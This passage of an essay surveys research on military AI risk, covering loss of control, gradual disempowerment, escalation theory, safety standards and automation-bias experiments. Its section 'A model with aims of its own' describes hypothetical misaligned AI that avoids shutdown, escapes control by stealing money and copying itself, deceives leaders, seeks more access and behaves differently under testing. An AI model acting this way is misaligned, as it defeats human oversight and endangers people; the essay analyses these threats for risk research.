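They list the military, critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes contexts. In these settings a malfunction would do severe harm, and complexity and short reaction times could let it spread before anyone could act. This is a decent reply to the argument that war removes several safeguards at once. Haste, secrecy and the other conditions of war become reasons to rate the military as more dangerous than other settings on the same scale.

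The remedy, giving a system only the access and permissions it needs, is also general. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) shows how an intelligence agency might apply it. In its hypothetical example, an AI assistant handles classified records, including 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Only some lines of the notes have a classification mark. An analyst with only a "secret" clearance asks for a summary. The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, propose markings for them and refer them to a human reviewer. But it might leak top-secret material by labelling those lines unclassified or including them unmarked.

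Pistillo and colleagues start from the wrong answers, list the permissions that each one would require, and look for any that the right answer does not need. In this example, those are editing the notes to add markings and writing summaries from unmarked lines. If the agency withdraws both, the assistant can still do its job but can no longer cause the leak.

The example is an invented exam question, not a trial on a working system. The method also helps only when the wrong action needs a permission that the right one does not, and this limit matters more for weapons than for paperwork. The permission to fire that lets a weapon hit an enemy tank also lets it hit a bus. The army can reduce the possible mistakes by restricting the area, the hours and the types of target, but it cannot remove the permission to fire and keep the weapon. The general approach then leaves only the blunter option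 of not deploying the system, which Stix and colleagues recommend for direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

### Control as getting what one set out to get

Much of what worries people about military AI falls outside this account. Stix and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if it involves a malfunction or misalignment, and they exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. Their definition would therefore not cover a targeting cell that approves everything an accurate system proposes.

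Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a broader account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They say that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome was not going to happen anyway. On this definition, a person, company, army or country can be in control, and can lose control without any AI gaining it.

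Chin and colleagues name four conditions for being in control. As an example, suppose a military command staff relies on AI, and the government orders it to destroy an enemy's air defences within two weeks without drawing in a third country.

1. The staff must be able to set goals and change them. If the enemy offers a ceasefire on the fifth day, someone has to be able to drop the original plan. This gets harder if the planning software keeps producing the next day's strikes and it is nobody's job to ask whether they are still wanted.

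2. It needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding, acting, and then sensing again. Old intelligence that leaves out a school is a failure of sensing. An exhausted officer who waves the strike through adds a failure of deciding, and an abort order that cannot get through the jamming is a failure of acting.

3. It needs enough capacity to respond to whatever happens, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. An air defence system that can shoot down any single missile, but not a thousand at once, lacks the capacity altogether. A staff whose officers may refuse a target but never do so has the capacity only on paper.

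4. The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If the developers rewarded the targeting software for the number of valid targets it finds, it may propose a radar station just beside the third country's border. That could be a perfectly valid target and a terrible idea.

The last two conditions often conflict, since strict rules keep a subordinate under control but leave less room to deal with surprises. Commanders already face this problem with people, and AI doesn't remove it.

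In this framework, loss of control over AI and erosion of human agency can both prevent the same staff from getting what it wants. The loop can break because a machine ignores orders or because an officer never questions the machine. Chin and colleagues therefore provide a better basis for one general category than Stix and colleagues do.

Their claims about war itself are fairly modest. They say there is no evidence yet that AI has driven humanity towards conflict by influencing its decisions, although AI has a growing part in the fighting. They argue that AI, unlike earlier weapons, affects what armies decide to do as well as what they can do. They mention Major General William Taylor, who in 2025 was consulting ChatGPT on leadership decisions that affected thousands of soldiers. For such uses, they recommend limits on where in the decision AI may be used, and a human overseer with the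 right expertise who has learned how this kind of oversight tends to fail.

In their most useful military example, which is hypothetical, a government uses AI to monitor its border with a neighbour it distrusts, and the system begins to make too many errors. Feeling that it has lost control of the border, the government sends in battle-ready troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbour mistakes the deployment for preparations for an attack, so the response to a small, fixable fault leads to hostilities that neither side wanted.

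But the example could also support the opposite view. If a shop's security cameras fail, the owner can hire ten guards without threatening the shop next door. In the military case, the danger comes from an armed rival who has to guess what the troops are for. Chin and colleagues leave for further work the situations where parties react to each other's moves. That is a large gap if the aim is to explain unintended escalation, because these reactions drive it.

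### Dependence that nobody can undo

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how people could lose control of AI gradually, without anything going wrong. In their first example, a company lets AI write emails, then run projects, then manage supply chains, and its competitors have to do the same or fall behind. Once AI sets the pace, companies need still more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

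The same reasoning applies to armies. A country that removed AI from its forces would be outmatched by countries that hadn't, so it cannot safely do so. In this scenario, people lose control without anyone seizing power, and each step looks sensible when they take it.

This account is mostly about the economy and gives the armed forces only a short paragraph, which fits the view that they are one route among several to a loss of control. A country that gives up AI risks defeat, rather than the bankruptcy a company would risk, but governments can negotiate mutual limits on weapons, an option that competing companies mostly lack.

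Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command, because they consider both increasingly essential to military strength. These are the first steps in the process they warn about. Their advice isn't necessarily inconsistent with their warning, since they also want humans to keep meaningful control over command, but it shows how strong they think the pressure to adopt military AI is.

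Dependence on AI does not by itself prove a loss of control. Modern armies already rely on radio and satellites that they could not give up without grave danger, yet few people would say they have lost control as a result. People still make the decisions that radio transmits. The argument works only if AI also takes over judgement and officers cannot then take it back. Hendrycks and colleagues infer this from competition, but do not show that it has happened to any army.

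In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments. States have had reason to look after their people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines do the fighting, one of those reasons disappears. Human soldiers can also refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, whereas obedient drones would have followed the order.

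This harm can occur without a war or a foreign enemy, so it fits under a general category of people losing influence over the institutions they live under, but not under military escalation. Chin and colleagues treat gradual disempowerment this way, as loss of control at the scale of humanity.

### Red lines written into software

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how automated armies could kill almost everyone. In this scenario, robots make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a quarrel. Governments replace soldiers with drones to save lives and money. The fleets grow to tens of millions of drones, far too many for human operators to direct, so AI systems take over nearly all control.

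Political leaders then discover that they can look tough in negotiations by writing their red lines into the drones' software, so that any crossing triggers an attack without further orders. Each automated response is a little too strong and crosses another red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it technically difficult, and they look weak to their own citizens if they try. The machines can go on fighting even as people die out.

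Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as something to avoid, not as a forecast. They explain the political steps quite well but say much less about how a war between drones would kill nearly everyone.

They sort scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill. They have categories for deaths that nobody intended and for killing that an AI itself intends, but they count the automated red lines scenario as intentional killing by states, because governments built the drones to kill someone, even if they never meant to kill everyone. They compare this to the legal rule that someone who tries to murder one person but kills another is still a murderer.

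Stix and colleagues might not call it a loss of control either. The drones carry out their instructions and the policy behind those instructions is bad, so there may be no malfunction to act as a trigger. Chin and colleagues would readily include it, since the governments can no longer change their goals and make the change take effect. This disagreement is awkward for the "one route" view, because people could die when nobody can stop the weapons, and that would count as a loss of control on one general account but perhaps not on another. Supporters of the view probably have to choose the broader account.

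### A model with aims of its own

Misalignment depends less on military conditions than any other part of the general problem. A model may learn a slightly wrong goal in training, or one that looks right in training but proves wrong in other settings. Many possible goals would give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Stix and colleagues note that researchers have several approaches to preventing misalignment, but that nobody knows whether they will be enough.

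Military access could make such a model more dangerous by giving it things it would otherwise have to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that escapes civilian control. It has to steal money, copy itself to scattered data centres and hack into robots before it can do much in the physical world. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to notice. A model inside an armed force might already have a link to weapons, access to secret intelligence and users with good reason to act quickly on its output.

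A misaligned model might be able to cause an attack without controlling a weapon. If leaders relied on it for warnings about a rival, it could mislead them into ordering the attack themselves. It might also persuade its users to give it more access, a possibility that Stix and colleagues advise deployers to plan for with future systems. The pressure of a war could make people easier to persuade.

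Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control, but their evidence is now a year old and models have improved a great deal since. Still, military deployment gives an AI system only the opportunity to escape human control, not the capability or the tendency to do so.

The case for classifying harms by what causes them is most convincing for loss of control. A model that would misuse a missile battery would have acquired its aims in much the same way as one that would misuse a bank's payment system, and the same company might have trained both. If so, most of the fix would have to come from that company.

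Secrecy makes military AI harder to test. Outside researchers can test the public version of a model, but usually not with the classified data, instructions, connections and permissions it has in a military unit, and its behaviour may depend on all of these. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which Pistillo and colleagues include among the known failures of benchmarking. One response is to make tests more realistic, but that requires details that armed forces keep secret.

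Pistillo and colleagues suggest that defence and intelligence agencies generate the evidence themselves. This is sensible, since nobody else has the necessary access, but it means the organisation that wants to use the system also evaluates it. Independent testers with security clearances would help, though other scientists still couldn't check their results.

So even where the cause is general, militaries control part of the remedy. That is only a weak reason for a separate category, because the most important work on misalignment would still happen during training.

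### Does every failure then count?

If control is defined broadly, as reliably achieving one's goals, almost any institutional failure is a loss of control. Chin and colleagues' own examples include people missing trains, companies damaging goods and governments losing elections. They also mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during office hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. They class this as a lack of capacity. A category that includes both this case and a runaway drone swarm does not look very useful in a list of AI risks.

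Chin and colleagues accept this breadth. They argue that control is never all or nothing, so one always has to say who lost it and at what level. Low-level failures are normal, and often harmless if people can recover before the damage reaches the goals they care about most, so the important question is whether a failure spreads. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but it sank because five flooded.

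This works well for investigating an incident. In the Chinese ship case, an analyst lost control of the accuracy of a report, and commanders nearly lost control of whom they were boarding, but the US government kept control of whether it was in a fight with China. In the border example, the failure spread upwards to the decision between war and peace. An investigator would want to know why the first failure stopped before reaching that level and the second didn't.

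A heading in a list of risks needs firmer limits. One could count a case only if AI made a real difference, the loss of control affected a goal as important as staying out of a war, and people could not recover in time. The threshold that Stix and colleagues use could help define how severe the harm must be, preferably measured in lives rather than dollars. These limits would exclude the Swiss air force example but include the border crisis and the automated red lines.

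These limits would also remove much of the disagreement. The remaining military cases would mostly be ones in which AI helps to produce a war that a government did not choose and cannot stop, which is very close to what Garcia lists under a separate heading. The two sides would then be describing nearly the same events, and the choice between a heading and a subheading would depend mainly on whether armed forces need remedies that the general approach doesn't provide. On the evidence so far, they need at least a way to handle weapons that are dangerous because of the same permissions that make them useful, and a way to test models that outsiders are not allowed to see.

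## The case that it is an old problem of war and accidents

The two previous views start from AI and ask where the military cases belong, while a third starts from war. Governments stumbled into conflicts they didn't want, and complicated weapons killed the wrong people, long before militaries used language models. If AI only makes such events somewhat more likely, the useful knowledge is already in the literature on crises and engineering accidents, and neither a separate category of harm nor a general theory of AI control would add much to it.

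The researchers whose work supports this argument hold differing views, and few of them think military AI is safe. But their work suggests that people who treat it as a new kind of danger may misidentify the causes of that danger.

### Harm without a fault or a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the common division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of everyone involved.

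One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped cause and widen the war. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered.

The perspectives also lead to different remedies. People respond to an accident by looking for a more careful engineer, and to misuse by looking for a way to stop the culprit. In a structural case, replacing any one person barely changes the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

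Nuclear escalation is a standard structural case. Suppose a government in a crisis rates the damage from being attacked first at 100, the damage from attacking first and suffering the retaliation at 40, and the damage from peace at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to attack, the expected damage from waiting is 100*p*, so attacking looks better only when *p* is above 40%. Now suppose AI helps the government find most of the rival's hidden missiles. Retaliation would be weaker, so the damage from attacking first falls to 10 and the threshold drops to 10%. The rival can do the same calculation, so it now has more reason to expect an attack and to launch early, which raises *p*.

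No government decides by such a simple formula, but in the example war starts without a malfunction or a leader who wants it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the resulting fighting might not involve AI. They also say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

Incentives can also help cause what looks like a plain accident. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. An army that feared falling behind a rival could likewise switch off a safeguard.

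Structural risk is less clearly a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Sam Clarke wrote with Jess Whittlestone, treats it as a perspective on any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke later commented that even this was too abstract, and preferred to say that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, does call structural risk a distinct category, and gives special weight to feedback loops, such as distrust that speeds up an arms race, which then produces more distrust. But that category also covers social media and political polarisation, so it is far too broad to use as a heading for military AI.

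Clarke and Whittlestone's post offers a better label for the nuclear case: a "non-AI" risk partly caused by AI. That would put missile-hunting software on the list of causes of nuclear war, alongside the accurate missiles and spy satellites that raised similar fears earlier.

### Accidents that good engineers cannot rule out

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents to explain disasters in systems such as nuclear power stations. A system is prone to these accidents when its parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see (complex interaction), and when it has no slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, "normal" means that such accidents follow inevitably from how the system is built, not that they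 are frequent.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) retells the textbook case, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open and its indicator failed. The accident reached this point within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck valve.

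Testing cannot remove the problem because parts can interact in too many ways to check them all. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and a system with 1,000 parts has 499,500. These figures exclude three parts failing together and the effects of weather or an enemy.

Scharre finds the same pattern in a weapon that had no modern AI. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery registered an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so this amounted to an order to fire, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten. The missile hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

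Perrow's theory predicts rare but unavoidable accidents wherever military AI links systems more tightly, however good each model is. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, a 2023 essay, applies the theory to AI and finds that the systems are already highly complex and becoming more so. The remedy would be to add slack through delays, separate networks, and fewer systems that act immediately on each other's output.

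Members of a rival, more hopeful school of thought study "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of American nuclear submarines, which run dangerous and complicated machines with very few accidents. These organisations defer to experienced operators, learn from failures and let people on the spot depart from procedure. By this account, AI would be dangerous mainly in units that lack these habits, or where it replaces the people who have them.

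*Machine Failing (2024)* argues that both schools start their analysis too late, because they study what happens after the military has received the software. It cites an estimate that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in military aviation are made when engineers first develop the concept. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks, because the battery's clock lost precision when its computer ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't expect soldiers to leave the system running for so long, so nobody hurried to install it.

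That account fits military AI well. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), an Anthropic official said the chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The company also learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January raid into Venezuela. *Machine Failing* describes the same gap between developer and user with older products.

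Scharre does identify one way autonomous weapons differ, which is that many copies can fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 human guards has a 0.1% chance of firing at the wrong target on a given day, independently of the others. On average, one guard a day will do so, and the chance that all of them will on the same day is practically zero. If 1,000 guns replace them, all running the same software and receiving the same misleading signal, the average may still be one a day, but in the extreme case there are 999 days with no mistakes and one day when every gun fires at the wrong target. A neighbouring country can accept an apology for one stray shot, but a thousand at once look as if someone ordered them.

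Even simultaneous failure has precedents. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators, which engineers call a common-mode failure. AI would make such failures matter more in war, because armies have so far relied on soldiers not all making the same mistake at once.

### How an ordinary war can threaten nuclear weapons

The theory of inadvertent escalation comes from the Cold War and does not require an accident. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a conventional war could push leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992), used the military competition in Europe in the 1980s to argue that nuclear escalation could naturally accompany ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air.

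A navy hunting enemy submarines to protect its convoys might sink a few that carry nuclear missiles, because it can't always tell which ones do. The admirals would think they were defending merchant ships, but the enemy would see its nuclear deterrent shrinking and have to decide whether to fire its remaining missiles before it loses them.

The same problem exists today between the United States and China, and it does not depend on AI. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon acknowledged in 2019 that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could also damage its nuclear command. China might then feel it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

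Posen's theory implies that which targets are hit, and how fast, matters much more than whether a person or a machine picks them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that American forces, with Maven's help, struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If 2% of the targets in a similar campaign against a nuclear power also served its nuclear forces, 20 of those sites would be hit on the first day, before diplomats had met. The remedy, which planners could have used in 1985, is still to identify the sites that serve both purposes and avoid striking them. AI might help with that.

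There is some historical evidence that technology is a secondary cause of escalation. *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks (2019)* examined three Cold War cases and largely doubted that new technology was an independent, primary driver of escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided. Technology is more likely an intervening variable that carries the effect of another cause, such as a government's aims. Kroenig likewise puts politics before technology in an article on nuclear stability published by the US Air Force's Air University, arguing that new technology in American and allied hands would reinforce stability and that the danger lies in Russia or China gaining an advantage. Strategists in Beijing would presumably make the same argument with the countries reversed, which supports the view that politics matters more than technology.

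*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of articles, argues the opposite, that new technologies have undermined the assumptions of rationality and deterrence on which stability rested. Three cases are too few to settle this, and they come from a period when leaders facing a crisis often had hours to think. A finding that technology was secondary then may not hold if AI takes those hours away.

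### The standards that already exist

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They think talk of new dangers is itself harmful. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that armed forces already had demanding methods for deciding whether a machine is safe, and that AI companies are replacing those methods with vaguer ones.

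The older method starts with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power, held that society should set the limit and engineers should only measure the risk. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of routine living. Engineers must then show that a system stays within the limit in a particular use. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, specifies how often a protective function may fail when needed.

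| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

An emergency shut-off valve at level 2, for example, has to work at least 99 times in 100. Khlaaf and West write that AI companies instead test models on general tasks and claim, for example, that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or giving a number. They call this "safety revisionism". A military buyer who sees the words "safety case" may assume that someone has done the older kind of work.

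Keating cites reports that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, was wrong up to 10% of the time. That is the highest failure rate allowed at level 1, the least strict level. The comparison is loose because the scale is for devices that prevent harm and Lavender helped choose whom to bomb, but that difference is hardly a reason for a lower standard.

Khlaaf and West blame the change on the idea of an arms race with China and on speculation about existential risk. There is good evidence that the arms race idea had influence. In a memorandum quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The evidence for the influence of existential risk is weaker, because the Pentagon treats alignment there as something to sacrifice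 for speed. Many people who worry about losing control of AI ask for more restraint. Stix and colleagues, for example, would keep it from directly controlling nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues fit the accusation better, since they warn of lost control but still advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

### Can anyone test a model that keeps changing?

The usual reply to Khlaaf and West is that the old standards depend on a machine's behaviour staying the same. By a common statistical rule, testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 10% therefore takes about 30 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The result holds only while the system stays the same and the trials resemble its real use.

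Neither condition is easy to meet with current models. War on the Rocks calls the Pentagon's test-once, deploy-forever approach obsolete because generative models do many tasks and change constantly. If the supplier updates the model every month, the 30,000 trials have to be repeated each time. For some uses, it also isn't clear what would count as a failure. Testers can see whether a valve opens, but people may disagree for decades about whether a model's assessment that Beijing was bluffing was correct.

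Khlaaf and West accept that AI is nondeterministic (the same input can produce different outputs) and that it fails in ways people would not. They conclude that if nobody can show that a system meets the threshold for a purpose, the army should not use it for that purpose. This position is consistent, and it seems right for targeting. It also means that an army can use the old standards to decide when to refuse a model, but not to work out how to make an unpredictable one dependable.

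Safety engineering methods also do not check whether a model behaves well under test because it has detected the test. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, because of both enemy tampering and misalignment. Alignment research is therefore not just a distraction from safety engineering, though it is a poor substitute for safety engineering.

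The contrast with older weapons is easy to exaggerate, though. *Machine Failing* cites research showing that missile defences need vastly different software settings in field tests than in real use. Soldiers have long gone to war with software that nobody had tested under combat conditions.

### Killer robots and careless people

Some researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously doubt that autonomous weapons are among the greatest such risks. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, found it hard to describe a plausible way for these weapons to lead directly to a global catastrophe. They could imagine automated border patrols firing on each other by accident and committing war crimes, but not those war crimes alone amounting to a global catastrophe.

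The word "directly" matters because Clarke and Whittlestone still thought that the spread of autonomous weapons would raise the risk of a global catastrophe. They worried about false warnings of attack and about clashes that grow into nuclear war. Critch and Tsimerman have since described a scenario in which automated armies kill nearly everyone, but its weakest part is the explanation of how the drones would do so. These doubts therefore count much more against a category built around killer robots than against one built around military decisions.

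Keating thinks the bigger risk may come from how people behave when they work with AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers don't ask where their data came from or pass on the uncertainty. The false report about a Chinese ship looks like the work of such an officer. But Schneider added that AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. Her experience supports the view that the fault is old, but also suggests that it is getting worse.

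### How much does AI add?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, come close to stating the old-problem view. They study how smaller wars might draw in the great powers, and conclude that AI creates no new way for this to happen. Instead, AI raises the pressure to escalate and weakens the things that used to contain it, such as time to decide and a patron's ability to restrain an ally. AI is an essential part of the cause in only one of their three pathways, in which armies use small wars to try out AI and so speed up an arms race.

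Their model also shows why "no new route" is less reassuring than it sounds. Once a smaller war has started, the chance that it becomes a great-power war is:

chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that they escalate × (1 − chance that they calm things down)

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 20%, 30% and 95%. The result is 0.3%. If AI raises the first to 22% and the second to 36%, and lowers the third to 90%, the result is about 0.8%, more than two and a half times as high. Most of the increase comes from the last change, which doubles the chance that the great powers fail to calm things down, from 5% to 10%.

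Nobody knows the real numbers, and Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of each change, not its size. They also note that AI could help to manage crises. Uncrewed aircraft might help too, since a government that loses one has no pilot's death to avenge. But if the model is roughly right, the first place to look for new remedies is how governments step back from a fight.

Some old remedies should carry over with little change. Planners can keep nuclear command sites off target lists, and commanders can build in delays. After the strike on the Iranian school, Palantir changed Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, as a careful staff officer would in any war.

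Other remedies carry over less well. Structural risks call for collective remedies, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the treaty that limited missile defences during the Cold War. Inspectors and satellites can count launchers, but they couldn't confirm that a rival's software still contained a delay its government had promised, because of the verification problem that Fujimoto and Benz describe. The decision-support systems now in use rely partly on commercial models that may not have been tested enough for security and reliability, according to IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*.

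The old-problem view is persuasive about the causes and the kind of damage, but it does not establish that existing remedies are enough. For example, railways were only one of several causes of the First World War, but a government that wanted to avoid the war would still have needed a different railway timetable.

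## Does relying on AI weaken human judgement in war?

The worry that AI erodes human agency comes up in all three views of military AI, and researchers can partly test the facts it depends on. If officers keep judging for themselves when software advises them, much of the concern about decision-support systems disappears. The evidence so far is mixed. Cadets and soldiers in experiments trusted AI less blindly than many people had feared, but reports from real operations describe people passing on or approving things they had not checked.

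### How approval can become a formality

Suppose an officer has to approve every target a system proposes. At first the officer studies each one, but several pressures can then turn the approval into a formality, even though the rule requiring it stays the same.

The most obvious way AI can weaken human judgement is by leaving people less time to assess each target. According to Arab News, AI tools reportedly raised the output of Israeli analysts from roughly 50 targets a year to a peak of 100 in a day. A team that used to have about a week for each target would have less than 15 minutes at the higher rate, even if it worked around the clock.

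Time pressure has a similar effect, but it comes from commanders as much as from software. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both can be true because, if software saves an hour of gathering data, a commander can spend that hour checking the target or hitting more targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a hearing in Washington in September feared commanders would use the time to hit more targets.

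AI can also hide where a claim came from. An analyst who reads raw intercepts sees gaps such as a garbled word or a missing page, but a chatbot's summary of the same intercepts may read smoothly throughout. Defense One describes Princeton research suggesting that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence.

Skills fade without use, and an officer who can no longer assess a target cannot check the machine's assessment. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from following their intuition, which they need to spot rare exceptions. But armies can also lose skills for reasons unrelated to AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on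 counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people for these jobs. People who could have checked the new tools were therefore already scarce when the tools arrived.

Finally, it may be safer for an officer's career to agree with the machine. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false missile warning of 1983, said 30 years later that if he had passed it up the chain of command, "nobody would have said a word against it." An officer who overrules a warning and turns out to be wrong has no such protection. Fear of blame can also encourage restraint, because psychologists have found that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. That should make it easier to hold back a strike, unless the officer's superiors treat holding back as a failure of duty. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI will not change who is responsible for mistakes but will make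 people feel less responsible, and so perhaps more willing to use force.

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, describes agency in military AI systems as distributed between people and machines. On this account, the officer who approves a target makes only one of the choices involved. Engineers chose the training data, someone set the score at which a person counts as a suspect, and the software selected what to show on the screen and in what order. The officer can approve or reject the result but may never learn which alternatives the system left out. So an army could keep human approval and still lose much of the human judgement, because people used to exercise that judgement earlier, when they assembled the options.

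One objection is that blaming AI for weaker judgement overstates the software's role. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, argue that critics often blame the system for human error, unless the army's procedures tell operators to follow the system's recommendations without thinking. But people and software can both be responsible. If a procedure gives an officer a minute for each target, the people who wrote it have weakened the officer's judgement, and they may have done so because the software made that pace possible.

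### What happened when researchers gave people bad advice

Researchers who study automation bias also look for the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on either mistake in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

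The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden picture. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random. They could then keep their answer or change it.

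Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, people who knew the least about AI switched in about 20% of rounds, people who knew somewhat more in 25%, and people who knew the most in only 16%. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants also switched less if they had done well in practice. Those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time on the AI's advice, and those with perfect scores 18%.

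These figures measure how often people changed their answers, which isn't the same as automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice also counts as a switch. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so it was reasonable to listen to an adviser described as extensively trained. The experiment shows that knowledge and self-confidence affect reliance on AI, but the switching rate doesn't measure how often that reliance was a mistake.

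Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
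|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI's advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful, because nobody can be misled in a round where the advice is right. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Bad advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

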